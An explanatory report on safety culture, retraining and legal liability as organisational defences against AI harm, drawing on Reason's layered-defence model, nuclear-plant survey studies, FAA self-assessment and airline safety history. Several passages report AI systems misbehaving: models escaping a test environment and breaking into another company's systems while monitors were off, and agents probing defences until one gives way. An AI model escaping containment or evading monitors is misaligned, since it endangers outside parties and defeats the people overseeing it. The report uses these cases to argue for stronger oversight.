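# Safety culture, staff retraining and legal liability as ways to reduce harm from AI

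## What are safety culture, retraining and legal liability meant to do about AI harm?

Safety culture, staff retraining and legal liability are meant to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause by changing how people and organisations behave, rather than by changing the systems themselves. Airlines, nuclear plants, hospitals and courts have relied on them for decades. In AI, they could apply to developers, which build the systems, and to deployers, such as a hospital or a tax office, which use systems that someone else built.

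A safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety when safety conflicts with its other goals. Almost any company favours safety when it is free, so the culture shows only when a test result could delay a release or a careful check costs money.

Retraining, as a safety measure, means teaching staff again, at regular intervals or after an incident. It is for the people who build, test, supervise or use an AI system, and it concerns the jobs they already hold. The word has two other meanings in discussions of AI. Engineers "retrain" a model when they repeat its learning process on new data. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word in that sense to describe how records of biased policing can feed back into a model that predicts crime. Politicians also speak of retraining workers whose jobs AI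 has taken.

Legal liability means that the law makes someone answer for harm, usually by paying damages. Legal accountability is broader and also includes fines, prosecution and professional sanctions such as losing a licence. Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. In both cases the company pays after the harm, so liability prevents harm only if the company expects to pay and changes its conduct beforehand.

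### Reason's layers of defence

Much of the thinking about organisations and accidents goes back to James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article for doctors, contrasts two ways of looking at mistakes. The "person approach" focuses on the inattention or carelessness of the nurse or pilot who slipped. The "system approach" assumes that people will slip and focuses on why the defences around them failed.

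Those defences come in layers. Some are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, some are people, such as control room operators, and some are procedures. Reason compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice seldom causes damage, because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment.

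Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as when the operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, procedure writers and senior managers, and they can lie dormant for years. Understaffing and time pressure, for example, make errors more likely, while an alarm that nobody trusts or a procedure that nobody can follow weakens a defence directly.

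The earlier decision need not have been a mistake. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of the model, reports that Reason first wrote of latent "errors" and changed the word on the advice of John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, because a reasonable decision can also leave a weakness behind. A manager may have good reason to relax the restrictions on an AI model to find out what it can do, but doing so still creates a hole.

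Reason concluded that an organisation should address latent conditions first, because it can find and repair them before an accident, while the exact form of the next slip is hard to foresee. Larouzee and Le Coze also report his hypothesis that people higher in a hierarchy can create more latent conditions.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows both kinds of failure in an AI system. In March 2018 a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reports that the operator behind the wheel was watching a television show on her phone, which was the active failure. ETSC's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019) explains that the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking did not operate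 while Uber's own system was running, a latent condition already in place before the crash. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concentrated on the safety culture of the Uber division that ran the tests, and its chairman called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions".

*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes a version of Reason's model in which the holes open and close at random. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject that assumption because risk depends on how a system fits together, and accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. The objection is a good one. If a single deadline shortens the testing, tires the operators and leads a manager to ignore an alarm, the holes line up for a reason, and an extra slice protects less than it seems to. But Reason's own account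 of latent conditions leaves room for this, since one decision at the top can weaken several layers. The criticism therefore counts against treating the slices as independent, and makes the organisation behind them more important.

### Four routes to harm

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts AI harm by intention into accidents, deliberate misuse by people, and misalignment, in which a system acts against its developer's intent. To judge measures that work on organisations, it is more useful to sort harm by where it arises and who could have stopped it, which gives four routes to harm.

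Harm can come from the developer's own operations, before the product has any customers. The Uber crash happened during testing. Harm can also come from a product that malfunctions. In May 2016 a Tesla on its "Autopilot" setting failed to brake for a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the driver died. Dobbe quotes the investigators' finding that the car's control system was not designed to identify a crossing truck and could not do so. (They also faulted a design that let drivers stop paying attention for long stretches, so the routes can overlap.)

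Outsiders can misuse a system that works well. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside gave the example in 2023 of an invented company that releases a model even though its chief risk officer has warned about the model's hacking skills. A fairly inexperienced hacker then uses the model to try to break into a large bank. Lastly, a deployer's staff can use a system carelessly. Dobbe's example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials relied on a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud.

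The table sets out how each measure could act on each route. These are chains of reasoning, and any of them can break.

| Route | Safety culture | Retraining | Legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own operations | Staff report odd behaviour early, and managers accept the delay while someone looks into it | Engineers rehearse when to stop a test and whom to call | The company expects to pay for damage to outsiders, so it spends more on containing its tests |
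| Malfunctioning product | Managers hold back a release when testers find a fault | Testers study the faults of earlier products; a course cannot teach a flaw that nobody has found | Expected damages make a redesign look cheap |
| Misuse by outsiders | The developer looks for ways to abuse the system before release and restricts access | Reviewers learn to recognise suspicious use; the attacker is out of reach | The law threatens the attacker, and also the developer if courts hold it responsible for weak safeguards |
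| Careless use by a deployer's staff | Managers give staff the time and the standing to overrule the system | Staff learn where the system tends to fail and practise checking it | The deployer expects to pay for wrong decisions, so it pays for checks |

Retraining has the narrowest reach, because it helps only where someone lacked knowledge or practice. Kroll and colleagues describe a medical chatbot that recommends a drug the patient should not have, and a nurse whose job is now to catch such errors. More training will not help much if the hospital gives the nurse neither the time nor the information to check. They add that people who only serve as a backup to automation grow complacent and lose track of what it is doing. Dobbe, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, treats an operator's error as a product of the operator's surroundings. On that view, the hospital's managers or the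 company that designed the chatbot may be the ones who need to fix the causes of a nurse's carelessness.

Liability can affect every route, but it does so indirectly. An engineer deciding whether to stop a test is probably not thinking about legal damages. Lawyers, insurers and managers have to turn the expectation of a lawsuit into a rule or a budget before it changes what the engineer does. Culture influences that decision much more directly, though no court or regulator can simply order a company to have a good culture.

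Reason's article complicates the case for using all three measures together. He listed two of them, "retraining" and "threat of litigation", alongside poster campaigns and public shaming as habitual remedies of the person approach, which he thought stood in the way of safer hospitals.

How well these measures work depends a lot on whom they target. After the Tempe crash, Kroll and colleagues note, the safety driver faced a charge of negligent homicide. But the company had decided to run the car without its emergency braking, and punishing the driver does nothing about that decision, while damages against the company might. Likewise, a course for the managers who set the terms of a test addresses a latent condition, while reminding operators to pay attention does not. Reason's complaint is a strong argument against aiming liability and retraining at the last person in the chain, but a much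 weaker one against aiming them higher up.

### Why technical safeguards still depend on people

Technical safeguards depend on human decisions, so better engineering doesn't remove the need for safety culture, retraining and legal liability. AI developers already use safeguards such as sealed test environments and software that monitors what a model does. Someone has to pay for each safeguard, build it and switch it on where the danger is. When it raises an alarm, someone has to act, and people have to leave it on even if it becomes a nuisance.

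Uber had working emergency brakes but ran its tests without them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its existing monitors were not running on those tests. On-call staff had looked into an alert in June and let testing continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

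People depend on the safeguards just as much, because even the most conscientious team cannot respond to behaviour that its instruments don't show. Good design can also remove the need for some human decisions. Kroll and colleagues cite a factory safety rule from 1915, which says that if safety depends on a worker's action, the machine should be built so that it cannot continue until the worker has done it. An AI developer could likewise build its test system so that no test can start without a monitor. Managers would then need to make the right decision once, when they commission the system, instead of relying on engineers to make it before every test.

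### The case at its strongest

In 2023, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside published an early and full version of the organisational argument. They began with disasters that expertise and good intentions did not prevent, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory, which killed at least 66 people after a procedural failure and poor maintenance. They argued that AI is harder to manage than rockets or reactors. Reactor engineers work from settled theory and test their components to extremes, whereas AI developers do not fully understand why their systems behave as they do. Researchers at OpenAI once accidentally reversed the sign of a training reward while tidying up code, and the model learned overnight to write hateful and sexually explicit text before anyone stopped the training.

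If some accidents are bound to happen, the task is to keep them from becoming catastrophes. That depends on whether people notice trouble, report it and have the power to stop work. The three authors pointed to organisations that manage this with dangerous technology, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, and concluded that AI developers should build a safety culture as one layer of defence among several. They also favoured legal liability, because developers have the most control over their systems, and suggested that strict liability would push companies to reduce risks and buy insurance. They cautioned that these organisations' practices are not a panacea and that companies may exaggerate their commitment to safety.

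They presented Chernobyl as an accident that happened without competitive pressure, but that is open to dispute. Kroll and colleagues describe a Soviet leadership that demanded faster construction of nuclear plants, and a safety test that was delayed many hours into the night so that the reactor could keep supplying factories with end-of-quarter quotas to meet. No rival company was involved, but there was plenty of pressure to produce. If such pressure makes people less careful, shared values alone may not withstand it, and laws that make haste expensive become more important.

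The argument holds only if culture helped cause the good safety records. Organisations with few accidents may also have strict regulators, generous budgets and mature equipment, and any of these could explain their records. James Reason conceded that safety researchers knew more about what causes accidents than about how to avoid them.

It must also be possible to change a culture on purpose. Kroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can simply install one. They point out that permission to raise a concern does not prevent an accident unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive.

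The change also has to go beyond paperwork. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) studied the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and concluded that organisations can comply fully with every safety process and still cause a catastrophe. Outsiders currently have few ways to tell whether a company's documented safety culture is real. Audits of organisational safety are not common in AI, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) urges auditors to examine whether a company looks for latent weaknesses before an incident, as well as whether it has a policy.

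Retraining can reduce harm only if it changes what people do for longer than a few weeks, and only if the original lapse came from ignorance rather than deadline pressure. Liability has to reach the people who make the decisions and cost them more than they gain by rushing. The company must also be able to pay, and the threat of liability must not frighten staff into hiding their mistakes.

All of this evidence comes from older industries, so it is useful here only if it carries over to AI. An AI agent is a system that carries out long tasks with tools and little supervision. Unlike the hazards in Reason's picture, which do not search for holes, an agent can try one hole after another until it gets through, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

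## What is a safety culture, and do organisations that have one suffer fewer accidents?

The term "safety culture" dates from the review of the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986. INSAG, a panel of safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), found the root cause of the accident in "the so-called human element". It recommended better training, audits to catch complacency, and a constant awareness among staff of what could happen if they departed from procedure. It concluded that good procedures would not be enough unless plants also created and maintained a "nuclear safety culture".

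INSAG took another five years to define the term. J.N. Sorensen, who worked for an advisory committee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traced the history in NRC's *Safety Culture* (2002). In 1988 INSAG described a safety culture as "personal dedication and accountability" and attached a list of management practices the industry already favoured. Sorensen thought readers could easily dismiss the idea at that stage as "another one of those things that seem like a good idea". INSAG's more careful definition of 1991 described a safety culture as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which makes sure that nuclear safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants.

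This definition covers an organisation's structure as well as its people's attitudes, but it leaves open how much attention an issue warrants, which is what managers and engineers usually disagree about. The NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, which the US regulator adopted in 2011, addresses this disagreement more directly by defining a nuclear safety culture as the values and behaviours that result from a collective commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals", such as production, schedule and cost.

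Researchers have never agreed on a definition of safety culture. *A Literature Review of Safety Culture* (Cole, Stevens-Adams and Wenner, 2013) lists more than a dozen definitions and reports that researchers have divided safety culture into between two and 19 components.

Many accounts of safety culture borrow from the organisational theorist Edgar Schein, who described three levels of culture. Artefacts are the things a visitor notices, such as the layout of the offices or the way people address each other. Espoused values are what the organisation claims to believe. The deepest level is shared assumptions, which staff take so much for granted that they may be unable to describe them. The levels can contradict each other. Massey Energy, which owned the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, promised its employees "the best possible well-being" in its mission statement. Cole and colleagues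 recount that before a fatal explosion there in 2010, miners saw engineers rewire methane detectors under a manager's supervision so that work could continue.

Safety climate, meaning what staff say about safety at one moment, is easier to measure than safety culture. Some researchers compare culture to a person's character and climate to their mood. Most studies of "safety culture" rely on surveys, so they may have measured climate instead.

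### Ten traits and how to spot them

The NRC's policy statement lists nine traits of a positive safety culture. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the owners of American plants set up after the Three Mile Island accident, had already published eight principles in *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004). It later replaced them with ten traits, which the website What Is Nuclear lists in *Traits of a healthy nuclear safety culture* (2022). Nine of the ten correspond to the NRC's, and the tenth is decision-making. After public workshops between 2011 and 2013, NRC staff and the industry agreed on a common vocabulary for the traits.

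For each trait, the last column of the table gives one behaviour that an outsider could look for. Most are adapted from INPO's 2004 principles, which came with lists of observable attributes.

| Trait | What it asks for | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Leaders show a commitment to safety in their decisions | Managers turn up to oversee tests that could affect safety |
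| Problem identification and resolution | Staff find problems, evaluate them and correct them promptly | Each reported problem has a priority and a record of progress, and someone fixes it on time |
| Personal accountability | Everyone takes responsibility for safety | Employees can explain their own safety duties, and their written job descriptions agree |
| Work processes | The planning and control of work keep it safe | Maintenance workers have an approved work order before they start |
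| Continuous learning | The organisation looks for lessons and applies them | Staff can explain what went wrong in accidents at other plants |
| Environment for raising concerns | People can raise concerns without fear of retaliation | An employee who raises a concern hears what the plant did about it |
| Safety communication | Communication keeps its focus on safety | Before an important operation, managers tell workers what would make them abort it |
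| Respectful work environment | People trust and respect each other | Staff have a fair procedure for settling professional disagreements, and use it |
| Questioning attitude | People avoid complacency and challenge existing conditions | Workers stop when they are unsure what is happening |
| Decision-making (INPO only) | Decisions put safety first | Operators put the plant in a safe condition when something unexpected happens, and senior managers back them |

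Some of these traits are much easier to check than others. An assessor can look up a work order, but could spend a week at a plant without seeing anyone stop work because of a doubt. The traits also carry little legal weight. In a 2012 brochure, the NRC told companies that its policy statement is not a regulation and that it does not monitor the traits themselves.

### How assessors judge a culture, and how to fool them

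Assessors mainly use surveys, interviews, observation and document review. A survey is the cheapest way to question a large workforce, and it produces scores that an organisation can compare between sites or years. But people may give the answers they feel they should give, as Cole and colleagues note, so a survey may not predict how they will behave. In *Safety Culture* (2024), a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, treated the scores as the least important part of an assessment and valued surveys mainly for the conversations they start between managers and staff. Organisations could also inflate their scores by holding the survey just after a popular announcement, or by telling employees that everyone's bonus depends on the result.

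Interviews allow follow-up questions. Under the NRC's inspection procedures, assessors can ask people for situations that illustrate the attitudes they describe. It is harder to invent a convincing account of the last time safety delayed a job than to claim that safety comes first. But interviewees cannot report assumptions they are unaware of, and they may worry that a manager will recognise their remarks. Managers can also coach staff beforehand or influence whom the assessor meets.

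Observation gets closer to what people do. An assessor might count how often supervisors mention safety when they talk to their teams. But the most revealing moments, when safety conflicts with a deadline, are rare and often happen in meetings outsiders don't attend. People also tend to follow the rules more closely when watched, and a plant that knows the date of a visit can put its best team on shift.

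Documents cover years of work that nobody could observe in person. Maintenance backlogs, missed audits, staff turnover and overdue repairs can point to a weak culture. But records contain only what people chose to write down. Kroll and colleagues describe a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank which showed that rising interest rates would hurt its bond portfolio. The bank's risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off a run, and it collapsed. An auditor with a checklist could have missed the problem, because the records would have shown a completed stress test and a recently updated model.

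Low numbers of incident reports can mean that there are few problems or that staff keep quiet about them. Using several assessment methods together makes deception harder because the accounts have to match. If a survey suggests that people feel free to report mistakes but the files contain almost no reports, the assessor can ask about the discrepancy.

### The US aviation regulator's assessment of itself

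The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has found all this difficult, even though its job is to keep aviation safe. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA's Office of Aviation Safety, which certifies aircraft, pilots and airlines, to assess its own safety culture every year, partly by surveying its employees. The National Academies committee reviewed the first two assessments.

In September 2022 a contractor sent employees a general questionnaire about workplace culture with 13 extra questions, mostly about reporting safety concerns. Only 30% responded. Their answers suggested the office was more "passive/defensive" and less "constructive" than its senior managers wanted. The committee thought drawing conclusions about safety from those categories required a considerable leap, and some employees could not see what the questions had to do with their work.

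For the second survey, held in autumn 2023, FAA researchers wrote more than 80 questions. Most were about ten traits that the IAEA had published in 2020, which closely resemble the American ones. Each employee received only 20 questions, which took less than eight minutes on average, and an outside party ran the survey to keep it anonymous. The response rate rose to 37%, near the 40% that is normal for US federal employees but well below the 70% or more that the NRC gets when it surveys its own staff.

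FAA officials told the committee that employees felt free to speak up without fear of retribution. They saw room for improvement in how leaders explained their decisions, how the office shared lessons, and how visible senior leaders were as role models. The finding about retribution is somewhat uncertain because 63% of the staff did not answer the survey, and people who fear their employer have good reason to ignore its surveys. The mix of managers and front-line staff among the respondents resembled that of the whole office, but fearful employees may still have been less likely to respond. Because the office changed its questionnaire between the two years, it could not tell whether its culture had improved.

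The committee approved of the new questionnaire. But by March 2024 the second assessment was still unfinished, and the committee had seen no evidence that the most senior managers were involved in learning from the results. It also considered an annual survey too frequent, because the culture of a large organisation changes slowly. It recommended that Congress let the office spend alternate years on focus groups and on telling employees what it had learned and changed. Employees will probably not answer a survey if they never heard what came of the previous one.

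Assessing other organisations is harder still. The FAA decided that a full assessment of each airline, with surveys, workshops and interviews, would take too many resources and too much specialised expertise. Instead it added prompts to its existing inspection tools so that inspectors would record signs of a weak culture.

### The evidence from American nuclear plants

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared a survey of nuclear workers with their plants' records. Morrow and Barnes worked at the NRC and Koves at INPO. Their positions gave them data on nearly the whole industry, but both organisations had spent years promoting safety culture.

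The survey ran from June to August 2010. It went to 6,333 people, about 100 chosen at random from each site, and 48% responded. The researchers kept 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, 97% of the sites in operation. Participants rated their agreement with 110 statements on a seven-point scale. The researchers dropped the statements that worked badly and sorted the remaining 60 into nine factors, such as management commitment, questioning attitude and training quality. They then averaged the answers to give each site an overall score. The mean was 5.61, so most people thought fairly well of their plant.

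They compared these scores with 11 measures of performance for 2010 and then for 2011. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for such a comparison, so most of the measures track smaller problems that could be warning signs. Some track physical events, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns. Others depend on the judgement of NRC inspectors, who can attribute a fault to a broader weakness in how the plant manages human performance, handles problems or treats people who raise concerns.

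The table shows how the overall survey score correlated with each measure. Correlations range from −1 to 1. A negative figure here means that sites with higher scores tended to have fewer problems, and a figure near zero means little or no relationship. An asterisk marks figures statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | 2010 (same year) | 2011 (next year) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
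| Safety allegations made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| All inspection findings attributed to a broader weakness | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Findings attributed to human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Findings attributed to poor handling of problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring weaknesses that the plant was not dealing with adequately | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Level of extra NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
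| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Rate of events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Rate of accidents to staff | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one measure that the other accounts for. The survey scores accounted for about 14% of the variance between sites in unplanned shutdowns in 2010 (0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.14), and about 7% in 2011. Other factors, such as the age of the equipment and luck, accounted for the rest.

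These relationships are small but unlikely to be due to chance. Thirteen of the 22 correlations were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one, although this comparison is rough because the measures overlap. Three measures had significant correlations in both years: unplanned shutdowns, the handling of problems, and chemical impurities. The findings on the handling of problems come from inspections and are weaker evidence than the other two, because an inspector who already thinks poorly of a plant's culture may be quicker to see a broader weakness there.

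The only measure that counted injuries had no significant relationship with the survey scores in either year. Morrow and colleagues suggested that accidents to staff may be less relevant to a plant's safety culture than the other measures, and noted that accidents can be too few to reveal much. They may well be right, but the study then links good survey scores to a smoothly running plant and does not show that workers at plants with good scores suffered fewer injuries.

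Some of the study's larger figures also need adjusting downward. Together, the nine factors accounted for 52% of the variance in allegations in 2010 and 48% in 2011. But with only 63 sites, nine sets of random numbers would account for about 15% on average. The standard correction for this lowers the two figures to 43% and 39%, and lowers the figure for shutdowns in 2011 from 20% to 6%.

Results for single factors could be unstable. Sites where staff rated their training highly had fewer shutdowns in 2010, with a correlation of −0.46, but a year later the correlation was only −0.09. Statements about personal responsibility for safety predicted very little, probably because almost everyone agreed with them. Their average score was 6.54 out of 7, which is consistent with people answering as they think they should.

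### Which way does the causation run?

Studies in other industries have found relationships of a similar size. Morrow and colleagues summarise three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Christian and colleagues (2009) found an average correlation of −0.39 between an organisation's safety climate and safety outcomes across six studies. Beus and colleagues (2010) found −0.24 between climate and injury rates across 11 studies. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance explained, about 15% and 6%. Both correlations were adjusted for imprecise measurement, which made them stronger than the raw correlations.

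Climate was more strongly related to safe behaviour, such as following procedures, with correlations from 0.43 to 0.61. But employees in those studies reported on their own behaviour, and someone who likes their employer or wants to look good will give favourable answers about both the climate and their behaviour.

None of this shows that a good climate prevents accidents. Accidents also change what people say about the climate. After a colleague is badly hurt, staff may decide that managers never cared about safety. A third factor, such as a generous budget, may also explain both the good climate and the low number of accidents.

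The nuclear study has the same problems. Its 2010 figures cover the full calendar year, so some of the shutdowns happened before staff filled in the survey that summer and could have influenced their answers. The 2011 figures come after the survey, but a plant that was struggling in 2010 was probably still struggling in 2011, and the researchers did not adjust for its earlier record. They stated that their data cannot establish a cause.

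If climate and accidents were related only because accidents sour people's opinions, the relationship should be strongest for accidents before the survey. The third meta-analysis, by Clarke (2006), found the reverse. The average correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.22 in 25 studies of past accidents and 0.35 in six studies that followed people forward in time. In the nuclear study, the 11 correlations average −0.26 for the same year and −0.27 for the next, so the relationship did not fade. This is some evidence that climate affects later safety, although there are only six forward-looking studies in the meta-analysis and a lasting third factor would produce the same pattern.

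Studies that follow the same workplaces over time have mixed results. Neal and Griffin (2006) tracked work groups for five years and found that a better safety climate led to more motivation to work safely, and then to safer behaviour. Safer behaviour predicted fewer accidents in the following year, but the climate score did not predict them directly. Zohar (2000) did find a direct link between the climate in groups at one manufacturing company and minor injuries over the next five months. A study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations found a link in the expected direction, but the study was too small for the result to be statistically significant.

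Cole and colleagues, who reviewed the field a year before the nuclear study appeared, found few studies that measured both safety culture and performance, and called the relationship between them "tenuous at best". But they accepted that many studies link safety *climate* to performance. Climate, or what staff say about safety, is modestly related to how safe their workplace is. Hardly anyone has measured the deeper assumptions that Schein described, so their effect on accidents is unknown.

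Accident investigations don't show whether organisations with a safety culture suffer fewer accidents. Investigators named a poor safety culture as a contributing cause of the Texas City refinery explosion in 2005, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 and the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. But they look this closely only at organisations that have had an accident. Unless someone also examines similar organisations that had no accident, nobody can tell how many of them had the same faults.

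On this evidence, organisations whose staff speak well of safety tend to have somewhat fewer accidents and operating problems. This is probably partly because a good safety climate makes people behave more safely, but it is unclear how much of the difference that explains.

### Can anyone change a culture on purpose?

The best way to answer this would be an experiment in which researchers try to improve the culture at some sites, leave similar sites alone, and compare the number of incidents at each. Cole and colleagues found few such experiments. Most of the studies they reviewed either did not describe an attempt to improve the culture or did not measure what it achieved.

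The NRC reviews the plans that plants draw up to repair a weak safety culture. For *Review of the Literature Pertinent to the Evaluation of Safety Culture Interventions*, Branch and Olson (2011) searched for guidance on the NRC's behalf, including in research on public health and on organisational change in general. They found no single method for repairing a weak culture, and concluded that deliberate attempts to change established organisations are difficult and often fail.

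Branch and Olson found advice on how to make a safety culture programme more likely to succeed. Managers should first work out why people behave as they do. The programme should address people's habits, beliefs and motives together, and allow for departments that may have different cultures. Its designers should write down in advance how each activity is supposed to lead to the result they want, and check later whether it did. This advice is sensible, but much of it comes from efforts to change things other than safety culture, and Branch and Olson do not claim to know how many accidents it would prevent.

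The National Academies committee mentions a success story, Alcoa, an American company that combined a remarkable safety record with high profits in the 1990s under its chief executive, Paul O'Neill. This is good evidence that a company can be both safe and profitable, but much weaker evidence that O'Neill's attention to culture was the cause, since there is no similar company without him to compare it with. The committee also warns that an organisation may slip back when its leaders change, or when people grow complacent about weaknesses that have not yet caused any harm.

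Susan Silbey argued in 2009 that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system, and Kroll and colleagues base their doubts about installing a safety culture on her argument. They think culture affects which actions people regard as legitimate, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one, but does not carry out those actions. So nobody should expect one element of a safety culture to reduce risk by a predictable amount.

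One of their examples is the official critic, whose job is to look for flaws in a plan. In experiments with teams, appointing a devil's advocate has had limited effects when the dissent was not genuine or when colleagues saw it as a formality. A company can create such a post quickly, but it may provide only an appearance of scrutiny unless the critic is independent, can see the relevant information, is protected from retaliation and can influence the decision.

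This is a good argument against buying a culture programme and expecting a known reduction in accidents. It is a weaker reason to give up on prediction altogether, because the nuclear survey weakly predicted some of the next year's problems. Companies can also still test narrower measures. A company may not know how to create a questioning attitude, but it can require managers to decide before each test what would make them stop it, and then check whether they do stop.

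## What made airline travel safe, and how much of it was culture?

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found that commercial flying was about 39 times safer in 2018–2022 than in 1968–1977, measured by deaths from accidents and deliberate attacks per passenger boarding worldwide. The risk has roughly halved every decade, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
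|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports an average of one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016. Fatal accidents are so rare that one year's figures are a poor guide to the trend. In 2025, the latest full year, IATA counted eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board among 38.7 million flights, up from seven fatal accidents and 244 deaths in 2024. The crashes of an Air India flight and an American regional jet that collided with a helicopter near Washington caused more than 77% of the deaths in 2025.

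Progress seems to have slowed on another of IATA's measures, "fatality risk". It counts each crash by the share of people on board who die, so a crash with no survivors weighs the same on a small plane as on a large one. According to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), the five-year average fell from 0.21 per million flights in 2016 to 0.12 in 2019, and was still 0.12 in 2025.

Safety records also vary a lot between countries. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by their safety records, and passengers in the bottom group were 36.5 times as likely to die as those in the top group. Some gap was inevitable because the countries were grouped by safety record. But airlines everywhere can buy much the same aircraft, so a gap this large probably also reflects differences in money, maintenance, airports, regulation and habits.

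Barnett suggests that the long improvement in airline safety came from a combination of technology, extensive training, and the work of regulators and investigators. The study measured the fall in risk but did not try to estimate how much each cause contributed, so evidence for each has to come from elsewhere.

### Investigation, certification and cockpit warnings

Independent accident investigation is a rule. The Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, makes states responsible for investigating accidents on their territory. In the United States the NTSB investigates, and because it does not regulate airlines, it has no past approvals of its own to defend. But it can only make recommendations. Less than six weeks after the Washington collision of January 2025, which killed 67 people, it called for a ban on helicopters using one route while planes were using certain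 runways. The FAA responded promptly, according to a bill from the House Transportation Committee (2026). The NTSB also wanted many more aircraft to carry equipment that warns pilots of nearby traffic. It refused to support a congressional bill on the subject as drafted because the bill did not fully carry out its recommendations.

It is hard to measure how many lives investigations save. IATA found that states had completed only 63% of the reports they owed on accidents between 2019 and 2023. The region with the best completion rate, a group of former Soviet states, still averaged 2.26 accidents per million flights in 2021–2025, compared with 1.27 worldwide. But a report on a crash in one country can protect passengers everywhere, so comparing regions cannot reveal whether or how much investigations help.

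Certification is another rule. Airlines cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has approved the design. The effect of this rule is hard to separate from that of better engineering. In 2025, jets had 1.03 accidents per million flights and turboprops, which are propeller planes, had 4.08. The type of aircraft may explain some of this difference, but airlines that fly turboprops may also differ from those that fly jets.

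The evidence for one technology, cockpit warning systems, is more specific. A terrain warning system alerts pilots when they are flying too close to the ground. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes it as one of the technologies that have virtually eliminated the risk of American airliners flying into terrain while under the crew's control. The near disappearance of the one kind of accident a device is designed to prevent has far fewer possible explanations than a fall in accidents of every kind. Such crashes still happen elsewhere, including one that killed 48 people on a turboprop in 2025.

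### Pooled flight data and the joint safety team

Airliners record a great deal about each flight, including hydraulic pressure, thrust, fuel, wind, some of the pilots' actions and any warnings the aircraft gave (National Academies, *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation*, 2024). One airline's records may contain only a few examples of a rare problem, so US airlines pool theirs in a programme called ASIAS, which began in about 2008. By 2018 it had 46 member airlines and received data from operators responsible for 99% of US commercial airline operations. It also uses voluntary reports from staff, who can describe their mistakes without fear of punishment.

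The terrain warnings show how pooled data can help. ASIAS analysts learned from these reports that the warning system sometimes sounded when pilots saw no danger, and that pilots were becoming desensitised to it. The analysts identified what triggered the false alarms, the industry made two changes, and pilots reported fewer false alarms, although the FAA does not say how many fewer. The repair relied on technology, in the form of recorders and databases, and on rules that protect the information, but it began with culture, because pilots were willing to report that they no longer trusted an alarm.

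The changes came from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which the FAA and the industry formed in 1997. According to a presentation on the website of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, CAST's members include manufacturers, airline associations, pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions, and government agencies. They study data on accidents and risks, agree on remedies by consensus and adopt them voluntarily. By 2018 they had adopted more than 100.

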